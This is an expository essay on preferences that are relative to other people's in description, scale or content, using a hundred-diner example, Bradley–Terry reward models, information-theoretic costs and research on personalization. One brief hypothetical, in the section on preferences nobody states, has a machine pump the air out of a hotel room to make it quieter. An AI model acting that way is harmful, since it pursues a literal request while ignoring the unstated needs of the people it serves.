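# Aggregating and communicating preferences that are defined relative to other people's preferences

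## Three ways a preference can depend on other people's

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea over coffee. It can depend on other people's preferences in three ways. First, what someone has to say to communicate a preference can depend on how other people's tastes vary. Second, the strength of a preference has no agreed unit except by comparison with someone else's. Third, some preferences are about what other people prefer. An observer therefore can't always record each person's preferences first and combine them afterwards. Economists, philosophers, voting theorists and the engineers who train AI systems on people's judgments usually assume that this is possible, because they treat a preference as a fact about one person.

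### Preferences, utilities and aggregation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". They are subjective because they belong to someone, unlike the impersonal claim "X is better than Y". They are comparative because they compare one item with another, whereas words like "good" apply to a single item. The comparison is between options, not people, so "Anna prefers hot curry to mild" could be true even if Anna were the last person alive.

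A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the numbers only rank the options, then 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity and that social scientists should keep to rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then used choices between gambles to measure the strength of preferences without relying on pleasure.

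Suppose Anna ranks A above B and B above C. She is offered a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. The probability of A at which she is indifferent shows where B falls on her scale. If she needs a 90% chance of A before she will give up B, then B is close to A, and if 10% is enough, B is close to C. Like temperatures in Celsius, the resulting utilities have a zero and a unit set by convention, but their differences can be compared. Multiplying all of Anna's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, but it can change which option has the highest total when her utilities are added to another person's.

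Aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. *Social choice theory* (List 2013) describes models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective outputs. Aggregation is easy when no two people rank any pair of options in opposite ways, because the group can adopt every strict preference that any member holds without giving anyone grounds to complain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are several ways to proceed when preferences conflict, but none is plausible in all applications. Majority voting counts how many people rank one option above another and ignores how strongly they prefer it. Adding up utilities takes strength into account, but it requires measuring everyone's preferences in a common unit. Utilitarian philosophers invented a fictional unit for this, the "utile",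 and cost-benefit analysts use money.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Much current aggregation of preferences happens in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which stands in for the judgment of the people who made the comparisons. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

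People supply choices, however, and the reward model has to supply scores. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that became, in the words of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, "the backbone of reward modeling". It gives every option a positive strength *p*, and takes the probability that a judge prefers option *i* to option *j* to be *i*'s share of their combined strength:

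$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

It is usual to write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that scores can take any value, negative ones included. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two options with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins about 73% of comparisons and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, since only differences enter the formula. Doubling every score does change the probabilities, so Bradley–Terry scores have a unit of a sort, which comes from how consistently people choose.

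Developers train the reward model on recorded pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, adjusting it to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This penalty is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

The formula does not identify the person judging. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a separate reward function for each type of person, so the odds of preferring one answer to another can depend on who is judging. Standard practice fits one function to everybody's judgments, which, according to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), is like assuming a single user with the population's average preferences.

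### Description, scale and content

A preference is *relative in description* when what someone must say to convey it depends on how other people's preferences vary. For example, a listener interprets "I like spicy food" using what she knows of other people's tastes. She will expect the speaker to want much hotter food in a town where most families eat chillies at breakfast than in one where few people eat anything hotter than black pepper, though his palate could be the same in both. The speaker also leaves many preferences unstated, such as preferring fresh food to rotten, because the listener already assumes that everybody has them.

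*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the related observation that people use social context to specify what they want, but the algorithms that infer reward models from preference data don't account for this. Social context includes more than the spread of other people's tastes, but the observation does suggest that a record of someone's words or choices can lose information that a human listener would have supplied.

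A preference is *relative in scale* when its strength has a number only after someone has chosen a rule for comparing people. "I want it more than you do" expresses a preference of this kind. Suppose two sisters both want the last slice of cake. Offering each sister gambles would show how much she wants the cake compared with other things she wants, such as a biscuit or an extra half hour before bed. But to say which sister wants the slice more, someone has to choose a rule for putting their preferences on a common scale, such as giving each sister's best and worst outcomes the same pair of numbers, and a different rule may favour the other sister.

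A preference is *relative in content* when it is about what other people prefer, or about whether their preferences are satisfied. If a group of friends is choosing a film and one of them says "I want whatever my friends want", she has stated her preference in full, but nobody can work out which film she favours without asking the others. A mother who wants her son to have the career he hopes for also has a preference of this kind, as does a man who wants his rival's hopes to come to nothing. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman (1984) for the view, held by a minority of economists, that people have preferences about their own and each other's preferences, and that this makes preferences prohibitively hard to measure. RLHF does not reflect that view, because annotators say only which answer they prefer, and the usual formula does not include what they would like other annotators to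 prefer.

A preference can depend on other people's in one of these ways without the others. The taste for spicy food is about food, so its content isn't relative, even though the words for it depend on other people's tastes. The friend with no film of her own in mind has a preference that is wholly about other people's, but she can convey it in a few words to a stranger who has no idea what anyone in the group likes. Scale is slightly different because it matters for any preference when someone asks how heavily to weigh it against another person's, but not when a ranking is enough. The sisters' wish for cake is relative only in scale.

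A single preference can also depend on other people's in more than one of these ways. For example, someone may want the family to go on holiday wherever its keenest member wants to go. This is a preference about preferences, and it doesn't pick out a destination until there is a rule for comparing how keen people are. We therefore need separate answers for description, scale and content when we ask whether preferences that depend on other people's can be communicated and combined, and those answers could easily differ.

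### Wanting more than others have

Preferences that depend on other people's preferences are easily confused with the more familiar wish to be better off than other people. An employee who wants to earn more than her colleagues has a preference that depends on their salaries, not on their preferences. She can state it without knowing what they prefer, and salaries are already in a common unit.

A rough test is to imagine an observer who knows what everyone owns and earns but not what anyone wants. He can tell whether the employee has got her wish, but not whether the mother has got hers, because he would need to know what her son hopes for.

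Economists often discuss both kinds of case under the name "interdependent preferences". *Negatively Interdependent Preferences* assumes that individuals want a better position than their peers, and derives from this and some other postulates a version of the relative income hypothesis, on which well-being depends on relative standing as well as on material consumption. Zizzo, in *Preferences, Interdependent*, defines the term more broadly: a person's preferences are interdependent when her utility function depends on those of other people. The general formula in the same article is

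$$U = u(x) + s \cdot v(x, y, \lambda)$$

Here *x* is her own material consumption and *y* is the other person's. The term *v* represents her concern with how the two of them are placed, and λ holds any further parameters, such as the other person's intentions. The weight *s* lies between −1 and 1 and is zero if she is purely self-interested. In the simplest versions, an altruist has a positive weight and an envious person a negative one. These versions use only the other person's consumption, so her envy of a neighbour's new car is the same even if the neighbour secretly hates it. The definition, however, refers to other people's utility, and only a preference that follows it is relative in content.

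Status is hard to classify. *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a post about how to add up a population's wishes, raises the question of what clearly separates wanting to be of higher status from wanting others to be of lower status. Status may also consist partly in what others want. A collector who wants more stamps than his friends is comparing holdings, but if he wants a particular stamp because other collectors want it, he has a preference about their preferences, which would disappear if they lost interest.

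### A hundred diners and four dishes

A small example makes it possible to put numbers on these differences. A cook is to prepare one dish for 100 diners. The dish can be fresh or stale, and hot or mild, which gives four possibilities. Every diner gives freshness a weight of 3. They disagree about heat: for 60 of them it has a weight of +1.5, and for the other 40 a weight of −3. A diner's utility for a dish is

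utility = 3 × fresh + weight × hot

where "fresh" and "hot" are each 1 if the dish has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

| Dish | Utility for each of the 60 who like heat | Utility for each of the 40 who dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and hot | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Fresh and mild | 3 | 3 |
| Stale and hot | 1.5 | −3 |
| Stale and mild | 0 | 0 |

By these figures, each of the 60 diners would be indifferent between a fresh mild dish for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of fresh and hot and a one-third chance of stale and mild, since two-thirds of 4.5 is 3. If the diners chose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, each of the 60 would pick fresh and hot over fresh and mild about 82% of the time, and each of the 40 would pick fresh and mild about 95% of the time. The table also stipulates that a point of utility means the same for every diner, which no diner's choices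 between gambles could confirm.

The two groups rank only two of the six possible pairs of dishes in opposite ways, the two in which the dishes differ only in heat. Everyone prefers fresh to stale at the same level of heat. Between the fresh, hot dish and the stale, mild one, the 60 prefer the fresh dish and the 40 are indifferent. So the cook can rule out the stale dishes without objection from either group, and has to choose between the fresh, hot dish, which the 60 rank first, and the fresh, mild dish, which the 40 rank first.

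Giving the cook the whole table would be enough, but a diner ordering dinner says a few words at most. How much those words convey may depend on what the cook already knows about diners in general, so a diner might need to tell a new cook something different from what they would tell a cook who has fed this crowd for years.

The cook still has to decide what to serve. Mild food scores 1.5 points below the favourite of each of the 60 diners, and hot food scores 3 points below the favourite of each of the 40. What the diners said doesn't settle whether the cook may compare these figures across diners or should only count how many prefer each option. So far, the diners also care only about their own food. If some of them wanted the others to get the food those others like, the cook could not fill in their rows of the table without looking at everyone else's.

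## Why describing one person's preferences depends on how others differ

One of the 60 diners who like heat orders from the cook who has fed this crowd for years. He says "hot, please" and doesn't mention freshness, because the cook knows everyone in town wants fresh food. Then he moves to a neighbouring town, where everyone likes heat exactly as much as he does but half the people don't care whether their food is fresh. There he has to say "fresh, please" and can leave out the heat. His weights are the same in both towns, 3 for freshness and +1.5 for heat, but his order has to change because the people around him differ over freshness instead of heat.

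### The argument

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. A listener already expects certain preferences of a person she has never met, because she knows something about people in general. These expectations are the *population prior*.
2. She interprets whatever the person says in the light of that prior. A message therefore only has to convey how this person differs from what she expects.
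3. If everyone has the same preference on some point, and she knows that they do, there is no difference to convey and the point needs no words.
4. If people differ on some point, her prior leaves several possibilities open, and the message has to tell her which of them holds.
5. So the properties that someone has to mention in order to communicate a preference depend on how preferences vary across the population. They can change while the person's own preferences stay the same.

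Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) come close to stating this outright in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. In their model, people use an AI system to draft something such as an abstract or a news article, and telling the system what they want takes effort. Castro and colleagues measure that effort by how far a message narrows down the user's place in the population's distribution of preferences. They could have measured it against the system's starting beliefs, but chose the population to highlight that the effort depends on "how difficult it is to distinguish one user's preference from others". They borrow the idea of measuring effort by the uncertainty a message removes from economists' work on rational inattention, which treats attention as a scarce resource, and on costly persuasion.

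### Counting the cost in bits

Information theory puts numbers on steps 3 and 4. Suppose people fall into types, and a fraction $p_i$ of them belongs to type $i$. The *entropy* of this distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the sender and the listener both know the fractions, no code that identifies everyone's type can use fewer bits per person on average than the entropy.

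Among the 100 diners, 60% like heat and 40% dislike it, so describing a diner's taste for heat takes −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits, on average. Everyone gives freshness the same weight, so the only fraction is 1. Its logarithm is zero, so describing a diner's weight on freshness takes no bits. In the neighbouring town, freshness takes about 0.97 bits and heat takes none.

| Bits needed per person | Taste for heat | Taste for freshness |
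|---|---|---|
| The 100 diners | 0.97 | 0 |
| The neighbouring town | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 0.97 bits per diner makes sense as an average when a waiter carries all 100 orders to the kitchen at once. If the cook knows that exactly 60 of the diners like heat, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose which 60. Identifying the right one takes 93.5 bits, compared with 100 bits for a separate yes or no from each diner. The difference is small because a 60–40 split is nearly even. If the cook knew that exactly 99 liked heat, the waiter would only have to name the exception, which takes 6.6 bits.

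Diners also differ in how many bits they need, which the average doesn't show. In the code with the shortest average length, an answer with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so rarer tastes take more bits to describe. Someone who likes heat needs about 0.74 bits, and someone who doesn't needs about 1.32.

Entropy is seriously limited as a measure of what people should mention because it doesn't reflect how much a preference matters to anyone. If half the diners slightly preferred round plates to square ones, conveying each diner's taste in plates would take a full bit, more than conveying their taste in heat, although a mistake about plates would hardly bother them. A better measure would count the bits needed to keep the listener's mistakes small.

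### Tastes that vary by degree

It would be surprising if the taste for heat really came in only two strengths. If a diner's weight can be any number, an exact description would need infinitely many digits, so the sensible question is how many bits it takes to get close. For weights that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) there is an exact answer. Let σ² be the variance of the weight across the population, and let *D* be the average squared error that the listener can tolerate. The smallest number of bits per person is then

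$$R(D) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \dfrac{\sigma^2}{D} & \text{if } D < \sigma^2 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } D \ge \sigma^2 \end{cases}$$

This is the *rate-distortion function*, where rate is the number of bits and distortion is the error. If the speaker says nothing, the listener's best guess is the population mean, and her average squared error is σ². Each bit the speaker sends cuts the squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error. The population mean does not appear in the formula, so a weight that is the same for everybody takes no bits to convey, however large it is.

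We can apply this to the diners by replacing the two groups with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. The mean weight for heat is −0.3 and the variance is 4.86, so a cook who hears nothing from the diners will typically be wrong by about 2.2 points. One bit from each diner reduces the typical error to 1.1 points, and two bits reduce it to 0.55. The variance for freshness is zero, so the cook knows each diner's weight for it without being told.

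Castro and colleagues derive the formula above differently. Their user sends a signal equal to her true preference plus noise of variance $\sigma_U^2$, and the AI combines it with a prior of variance $\sigma_p^2$. The remaining uncertainty has variance $D = \sigma_p^2\sigma_U^2/(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_U^2)$. Their cost of communication is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\sigma_p^2/D)$, the same formula with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

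Describing preferences one feature at a time can waste words when the features are correlated. Suppose the weights for heat and garlic each have a standard deviation of 2 across the population, with a correlation of 0.8, so people who like one usually like the other. Most of the variation is then in how much people like strong flavours generally (variance 7.2), and only a little is in how much more they like heat than garlic (variance 0.8). If the cook can tolerate a squared error of 0.8 on each of these two measures, a diner needs 1.58 bits to describe their taste for strong flavours and none to compare heat with garlic. Describing heat and garlic separately, to the same accuracy, would take 2.32 bits.

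A similar rule applies to any number of features. People vary along independent directions, called principal components. For a tolerable error θ, the rule uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\lambda_i/\theta)$ bits for each direction whose variance $\lambda_i$ is larger than θ and ignores the rest. The best short description of a person therefore lists their deviations from the mean along the few directions in which people differ most.

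However, variance depends on units. If the cook measures salt in milligrams instead of grams, every diner's weight per unit of salt shrinks a thousandfold and its variance a millionfold, though nobody's taste has changed. Scaling each feature by how much it changes utility across the dishes on offer fixes this. Formally, let *w* be a person's true weights, ŵ the listener's estimate, and Δ the difference in features between two dishes. The error that matters is the average of $((w-\hat w)^{\top}\Delta)^2$ over the pairs of dishes that the person might have to choose between. If no dish contains saffron, differences in how much people like it don't affect this error, so nobody needs to mention them.

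Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, make a similar adjustment. They divide a product's features into two groups, each accounting for a share of the shopper's utility. The effective cost of describing a group is its ordinary cost divided by its share, so describing a group with a small share is a poor use of the shopper's time.

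### Saying less than the whole difference

The argument is about what a message must contain to be accurate, but someone who finds it tiresome to explain herself may prefer a short message and a result that isn't quite right. Castro and colleagues model this trade-off for a single feature, such as the length of an abstract or the political slant of an article. Each user chooses how precise to be to minimise the expected squared error of the result plus λ times the amount of information in her message. The AI returns a weighted average of her message and the population mean, and gives the mean more weight when the message is vague.

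Users close to the mean say nothing and accept the default. With the parameter values that Castro and colleagues use for their illustration, their formulas imply that this group includes everyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the mean, or about 61% of users. Outside this range, users say more the more unusual they are, and someone two standard deviations from the mean sends about 1.1 bits. If users can also do the job themselves with a fixed amount of effort, the most unusual ones do that instead of using the AI.

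The people who end up furthest from what they wanted are those whose tastes are unusual enough for the default to fit them badly, but not quite unusual enough to be worth explaining. Almost every message understates how unusual the user's tastes are, so the results vary less than users' preferences do. These are theorems about an idealised model in which users know exactly what the AI expects, and Castro and colleagues did not test them on people.

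Offering a choice can also take the place of a description. A cook who made both fresh dishes, one hot and one mild, could let the diners help themselves, and nobody would have to mention heat. Dong and colleagues study how much a shopper should tell an AI assistant before it shows her products. She sends a noisy message, the assistant updates its beliefs and recommends *n* products, and she picks the best. Sending the message lowers her payoff in proportion to the information gained, meaning the divergence between the assistant's beliefs before and after the message, and looking through the recommendations lowers it in proportion to log *n*.

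Their model includes step 3 from the start. They leave out any product that all users like less than some other product, as the cook can leave out the stale dishes, and assume that preferences over the remaining products are spread evenly in every direction, so there is no typical shopper to use as a default. The information in a useful message grows linearly with the number of features *d* and is approximately $\tfrac{d-2}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\rho^2}$ nats, where ρ measures how closely the message matches the true preference on a scale from 0 to 1. With 15 features, this is about 2.7 bits for a rough match of 0.5 and nearly 16 bits for a close match of 0.9.

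The best number of recommendations grows exponentially with the number of features, because the assistant has to cover the combinations that the shopper did not mention. Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features in which the best number is 15, but their stated growth rate of 0.15 per feature would make it nine. If the assistant samples products according to its beliefs about the shopper, then for some levels of effort the shopper does best to describe herself partly and then choose from several products. If the assistant can give extra weight to her message, then with many features she should rely entirely on describing or entirely on browsing, whichever takes less effort.

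### Faces, artworks and jokes

Whether the argument is useful in practice depends on whether people differ in a few directions or in countless unrelated ways. Higashi (2026) examined this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. He fitted a model that describes each item by eight numbers, which are the same for all raters, and each rater by four numbers, estimated from a few of that person's judgments. He then tested how well the model predicted the other judgments of people who were not in the training data.

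Higashi compared four versions of the model, each more permissive than the one before. The simplest predicts the same judgments for everyone. In a *reweighting* version, people can care more or less about each shared dimension but can't prefer the opposite end of it. A *reversal* version allows opposite preferences too, and the most permissive version adds a personal reaction to each item that the shared dimensions can't explain.

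For faces, an individual's preferences could be described by changing how much weight each dimension gets. In a set of attractiveness ratings by 2,501 people, the average rating of each face correlated at 0.590 with an individual's own ratings. Knowing 20 of that individual's ratings raised the correlation to 0.622. A listener who knew only the average would already have most of what there was to predict. The rest was how much the person cared about a dimension, since hardly anyone preferred the opposite end from most people.

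The results were different for art. Among 553 raters of paintings and other artworks, the one-size-fits-all version reached a correlation of 0.432. With 100 ratings from each person, the reweighting version reached 0.554 and the reversal version 0.575. A single axis, which closely tracked the preference for abstract over figurative art, accounted for 64% of the variance between raters' weights, and 28% of the raters were on the opposite side of it from the population as a whole. These raters were the tail of one continuous hump centred close to zero, rather than a separate group like the 40 diners who dislike heat.

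People can agree only weakly without having opposite tastes, as ratings of jokes show. The average rating predicted individual ratings worse for jokes than for anything else in the study, with a correlation of 0.34, yet allowing for tastes opposite to the average improved the predictions by less than 0.01.

The most direct evidence for step 5 comes from a second group of art raters, 129 university students in Japan and China who judged 2,345 of the same artworks. Information about the individual improved predictions by only 0.028, compared with 0.123 in the original group. Overall, 3.1% of the students had weights that pointed away from the population's, compared with 9.6% of the original group. By the entropy formula, describing which way a person leaned would take about 0.20 bits for a student and 0.46 bits for someone in the original group. The pictures were the same, so the difference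 came from the people or from how they gave their ratings. Higashi could not tell whether culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale was responsible. He also cautions that he did not preregister the analysis and chose the four versions after looking at the first dataset.

Describing people by the groups they belong to seems to lose a lot of information, though it is shorter. In four of Higashi's datasets, the numbers that captured a person's tastes contained little or no information about age, sex or other self-reported characteristics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes raters by short texts about their values, which keep over 70% of the useful information in examples of their ratings. Grouping people by these profiles explained the variation between them better than the most predictive demographic grouping did.

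### Common preferences and distinguishing ones

A list of what people most often want can look like a list of how they differ. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a small set of preferences that would cover most of what people want from a chatbot. They took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two language models, and asked GPT-4o to suggest why each person had preferred the chosen answer. GPT-4o's suggestions yielded 4,469 different labels. The researchers merged labels with similar meanings into 230 categories and kept the 21 that occurred in at least 1% of the comparisons.

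The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the original labels. The paper's abstract describes this as 89% of "preference variation across individuals", which is a much stronger claim. The most common categories are clarity, which GPT-4o gave as a reason in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Presumably almost everyone wants a clear and accurate answer, so these preferences aren't useful for telling one person from another. They still explain many choices because Chatbot Arena includes weak models, whose answers are often unclear or wrong, just as freshness would explain many of the diners' choices if the menu were full of stale dishes.

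Vodrahalli and colleagues make this correction when they compare topics of conversation. For each topic, they list the preferences that are most over-represented compared with the whole dataset. They explain that this is more informative about variation because it suppresses "the mean preferences of a generic person for accurate and clear responses". Humour then stands out for arts and humanities, although preferences for accuracy and clarity are still more common there. The same reasoning applies to comparing people. A user's request for jokes reveals more about her than a request for accuracy, which reveals almost nothing because most people want it.

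Subtracting a population's average also shows how much is left to describe about each person. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) separates the part of simulated users' scores that all of them share from the part particular to each type of user. Differences between types made up 31.7% of the variance in the group used for development and 50.3% in a group built from eight new handwritten profiles. The researchers wrote these users' personalities, so the percentages are not estimates for real people. They do show that how much people need to say about themselves depends on the population chosen.

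### The preference itself stays the same

It is tempting to conclude that preferences are themselves relative, so that there is no fact about what the diner wants apart from how he compares with his neighbours. The argument doesn't support that. A listener who knows the mean and hears the deviation can add them together:

$$\text{preference} = \text{population mean} + \text{deviation from the mean}$$

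Only the description of the preferences is relative, so the cook in the old town and the cook in the new one hear different words but both end up with a weight of 3 for freshness and +1.5 for heat. Similarly, "five degrees warmer than usual" means different temperatures in Oslo and Cairo, but someone who knows the local climate can work out the actual temperature.

However, the deviation doesn't show what someone likes unless the mean is also known. In the bell-curve version of the example, a diner whose weight for heat is 1.8 above the average of −0.3 has a weight of 1.5 and likes hot food. In a town where the average was −4, a diner 1.8 above it would have a weight of −2.2 and would want mild food.

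Forgetting the mean is an even worse mistake when someone combines preferences, because deviations from it average out to zero over the whole population. If a cook added up only what diners had told her about how they differ from one another, she would find no reason to serve fresh food. She also has to include the average preference, which nobody mentioned.

Averaging weights also requires the common scale assumed in the table of utilities, whereas the entropy calculation needs only the number of people of each type.

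### Preferences that nobody states

Everything so far assumes that the listener knows how people's preferences vary. Suppose instead that the cook from the neighbouring town feeds the 100 diners, with the expectations she formed at home. She thinks that half of them don't care about freshness and is 99% sure that any given diner likes heat. A code designed for her expectations would use one bit for each diner's taste in freshness and an average of 2.67 bits for heat, because she thinks "mild" is so unlikely that it takes 6.6 bits to encode. The total is 3.67 bits per diner, compared with 0.97 for the old cook. If she were completely certain that everyone liked heat, no message could change her mind.

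The diners would also have to know that they needed to say more, which is a bigger problem than the extra length. Step 2 requires the speaker to have a fairly good idea of what the listener expects. The diners have never had to ask for fresh food, so they will say "hot" or "mild" as they always have, and she may well serve them something stale.

Omitting such a preference can be worse than misunderstanding one that people do discuss. A stale dish is as bad for every diner as the wrong level of heat is for the 40, and twice as bad as the wrong level of heat is for the 60. The number of words needed to describe a preference is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, and people are likely never to mention the preferences they hold most strongly and most uniformly.

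Almost everyone prefers a room with air to one without, but hotel guests don't ask for air when they book, because a human hotelier already knows they want it. A machine that knew only what guests had asked for might pump the air out of a room to make it quieter, even though the same request for a quiet room would have been enough for a human.

Even when an AI has a prior over people's preferences, that prior can be inaccurate. Castro and colleagues consider an AI whose prior leaves out some of the more unusual preferences. Users with common tastes hardly notice, because they accept the default anyway. Nearly all the loss falls on users with uncommon tastes, who depend most on being able to explain themselves. If the AI's estimate of the average preference is slightly off in one direction, everyone's results shift that way, even those of users who try to correct for it.

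Such errors can build up if each new AI learns from what people produced with the help of the last one. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, and preferences are symmetric and spread continuously over a limited range, everyone's results eventually become identical. The population prior becomes a worse and worse guide to people's actual preferences, even though those preferences don't change.

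### Learning shared preferences from behaviour and text

One reply is that people don't have to state a shared preference if listeners can learn it in some other way. The new cook could watch the diners sniff the milk and throw away old fish. A language model trained on recipes, complaints about restaurants and advice on food poisoning has probably learned something about freshness. People rarely say they want air to breathe, but many stories describe people struggling to escape from a room filling with smoke.

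This is a good reply to the claim that a machine could never learn such preferences, but observing choices can also miss some of them. Choices reveal a shared preference only when the options differ in the relevant way. If every dish on the menu is fresh, even a complete record of the diners' orders won't show that they care about freshness. Chatbot Arena recorded so many choices in favour of clear and accurate answers partly because it also offered people unclear and inaccurate ones.

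Text has a similar gap because people write for readers who share most of their expectations, and they leave out what those readers already take for granted. A shared preference usually becomes visible when something frustrates it, as in a complaint or an accident report. If nothing has frustrated a preference yet, perhaps because nobody has ever been able to frustrate it, there may be very little trace of it in writing.

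*Humans interpreting humans*, a post about how to infer what people want, takes it as established that behaviour alone can't settle what someone prefers or how rational they are. A man who eats stale bread, for example, may like it, may not have noticed that it's stale, or may have nothing else in the house. Still, people agree in a great many cases. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, almost anyone would say that he is angry with you, and he would probably say so too.

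The post's explanation is that people understand one another with much the same mental equipment they use to understand themselves. It proposes assuming explicitly that one person's model of another's preferences is evidence of what those preferences are. A machine could then learn about the man with the stale bread by asking other people what they think he wants. The post concedes that people's models of one another vary between cultures and individuals. The method should therefore be most reliable for preferences that nearly everyone shares, which are the ones speakers leave out.

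## Stated preferences and ratings are read against a comparison group

Adjectives such as "hot" work a little like an efficient code for preferences. Speakers and listeners adjust what these words mean to suit the people or things under discussion, so the same word can describe quite different tastes in different places.

### How a listener works out what "hot" means

"Hot", "tall" and "strong" are *gradable adjectives*, which describe properties that come in degrees. No fixed height separates tall people from the rest. Linguists often represent the meaning of these adjectives with a threshold, so that someone is strong if their strength exceeds θ, which depends on the context. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) uses this definition to test how language models interpret remarks about tug-of-war players, including "strong for a novice player". The phrase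 "for a novice player" names a *comparison class*, the group against which a listener understands the adjective. Speakers often leave out the comparison class, and they hardly ever state θ.

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how listeners cope with this. Suppose a diner says "I like it hot". If the listener knew θ, she would rule out every ideal level of heat below it. The diner expects her to do that, and he weighs how much the words would help her against the effort of saying them. Because she doesn't know θ, she considers every combination of an ideal heat *s* and a threshold θ, and gives more weight to those that would have made him likely to say what he said. Linglib, an online library of formal models in linguistics, writes the rule as

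$$P(s, \theta \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s, \theta)\, P(s)\, P(\theta)$$

where *u* is the utterance and $P(s)$ is the population prior. The likeliest threshold is neither very low nor very high. If almost everybody counted as liking hot food, the words would tell the listener almost nothing and the diner wouldn't bother with them. If almost nobody did, she would be unlikely to hear them.

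We can work this out exactly when the diner's only alternative is to say nothing. Let *q* be the fraction of people whose ideal is above θ, *C* the cost of speaking, and α a measure of how reliably the diner picks the better option. If the listener starts with no view about θ, the weight she ends up giving it is proportional to

$$\frac{q}{1 + (q\,e^{C})^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 4 and *C* = 2, this is largest when about 10% of people are above the threshold, which on a bell curve is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Lowering *C* to about 1.6 moves the most likely threshold down to one standard deviation above the mean. The formula depends on θ only through *q*, so the most likely threshold is the same number of standard deviations above the mean in any town where tastes follow a bell curve, however hot the local food is.

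### A traveller between two towns

Suppose people in two towns give their ideal heat on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first town the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, and in the second the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1. In both towns, "I like it hot" means more than one standard deviation above the town's mean, and "I like it mild" means more than one below. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the people who can truthfully say "hot" have an average ideal about 1.53 standard deviations above their town's mean.

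| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| "Hot" means an ideal above | 6 | 8 |
| Average ideal a listener infers from "hot" | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| "Mild" means an ideal below | 2 | 6 |
| Average ideal a listener infers from "mild" | 0.9 | 5.5 |

A man from the first town whose ideal is 6.5 correctly says there that he likes hot food. If he says the same in the second town, the cook will aim for 8.5, which is two points too hot for him. A woman from the second town whose ideal is 5.5 gets an even worse result in the first town. If she asks for mild food, as she does at home, she will get something close to 1, although she likes more heat than most people in the first town do. She would do better to say nothing, because the cook would then aim for the local average of 4.

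A listener who knows where the traveller comes from can do better. Tessler and Goodman have worked on models in which the listener also infers the comparison class. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gives the example of "tall", which might mean tall for a basketball player or tall for a person. The listener treats the class as another unknown and uses a different prior for each class.

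A simplified version shows how this would help the man from the first town. The cook in the second town knows that the mean ideal in his town is 4, and she thinks he is equally likely to be using his own town's cut-off for "hot", which is 6, or the local one, which is 8. Among people from his town, 16% have an ideal above 6 and 2% have one above 8. She should be about 87% confident that he means hot by his own town's standards, and her estimate of his ideal falls from 8.5 to about 7.3. If he had said "mild", she would have favoured the local standard by the same reasoning, because 84% of people from his town would count as liking mild food in hers.

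### Words for kinds of people

Other people's tastes also seem to influence which words exist. English has "vegetarian", "teetotaller" and "picky eater", but no everyday word for someone who prefers fresh food to rotten. Such a word would apply to nearly everybody. English does have the word "fresh", because food varies in freshness even where people share the same opinion of freshness.

The *lexical hypothesis* in personality psychology is a general version of this idea. It holds that speakers of a language tend to develop words for the differences between people that matter to them, so psychologists can find the important differences by studying the dictionary. Saucier (2007), in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, restricts the term "personality" to fairly stable attributes on which individuals differ, because being human or living on Earth hardly describes anyone's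 personality.

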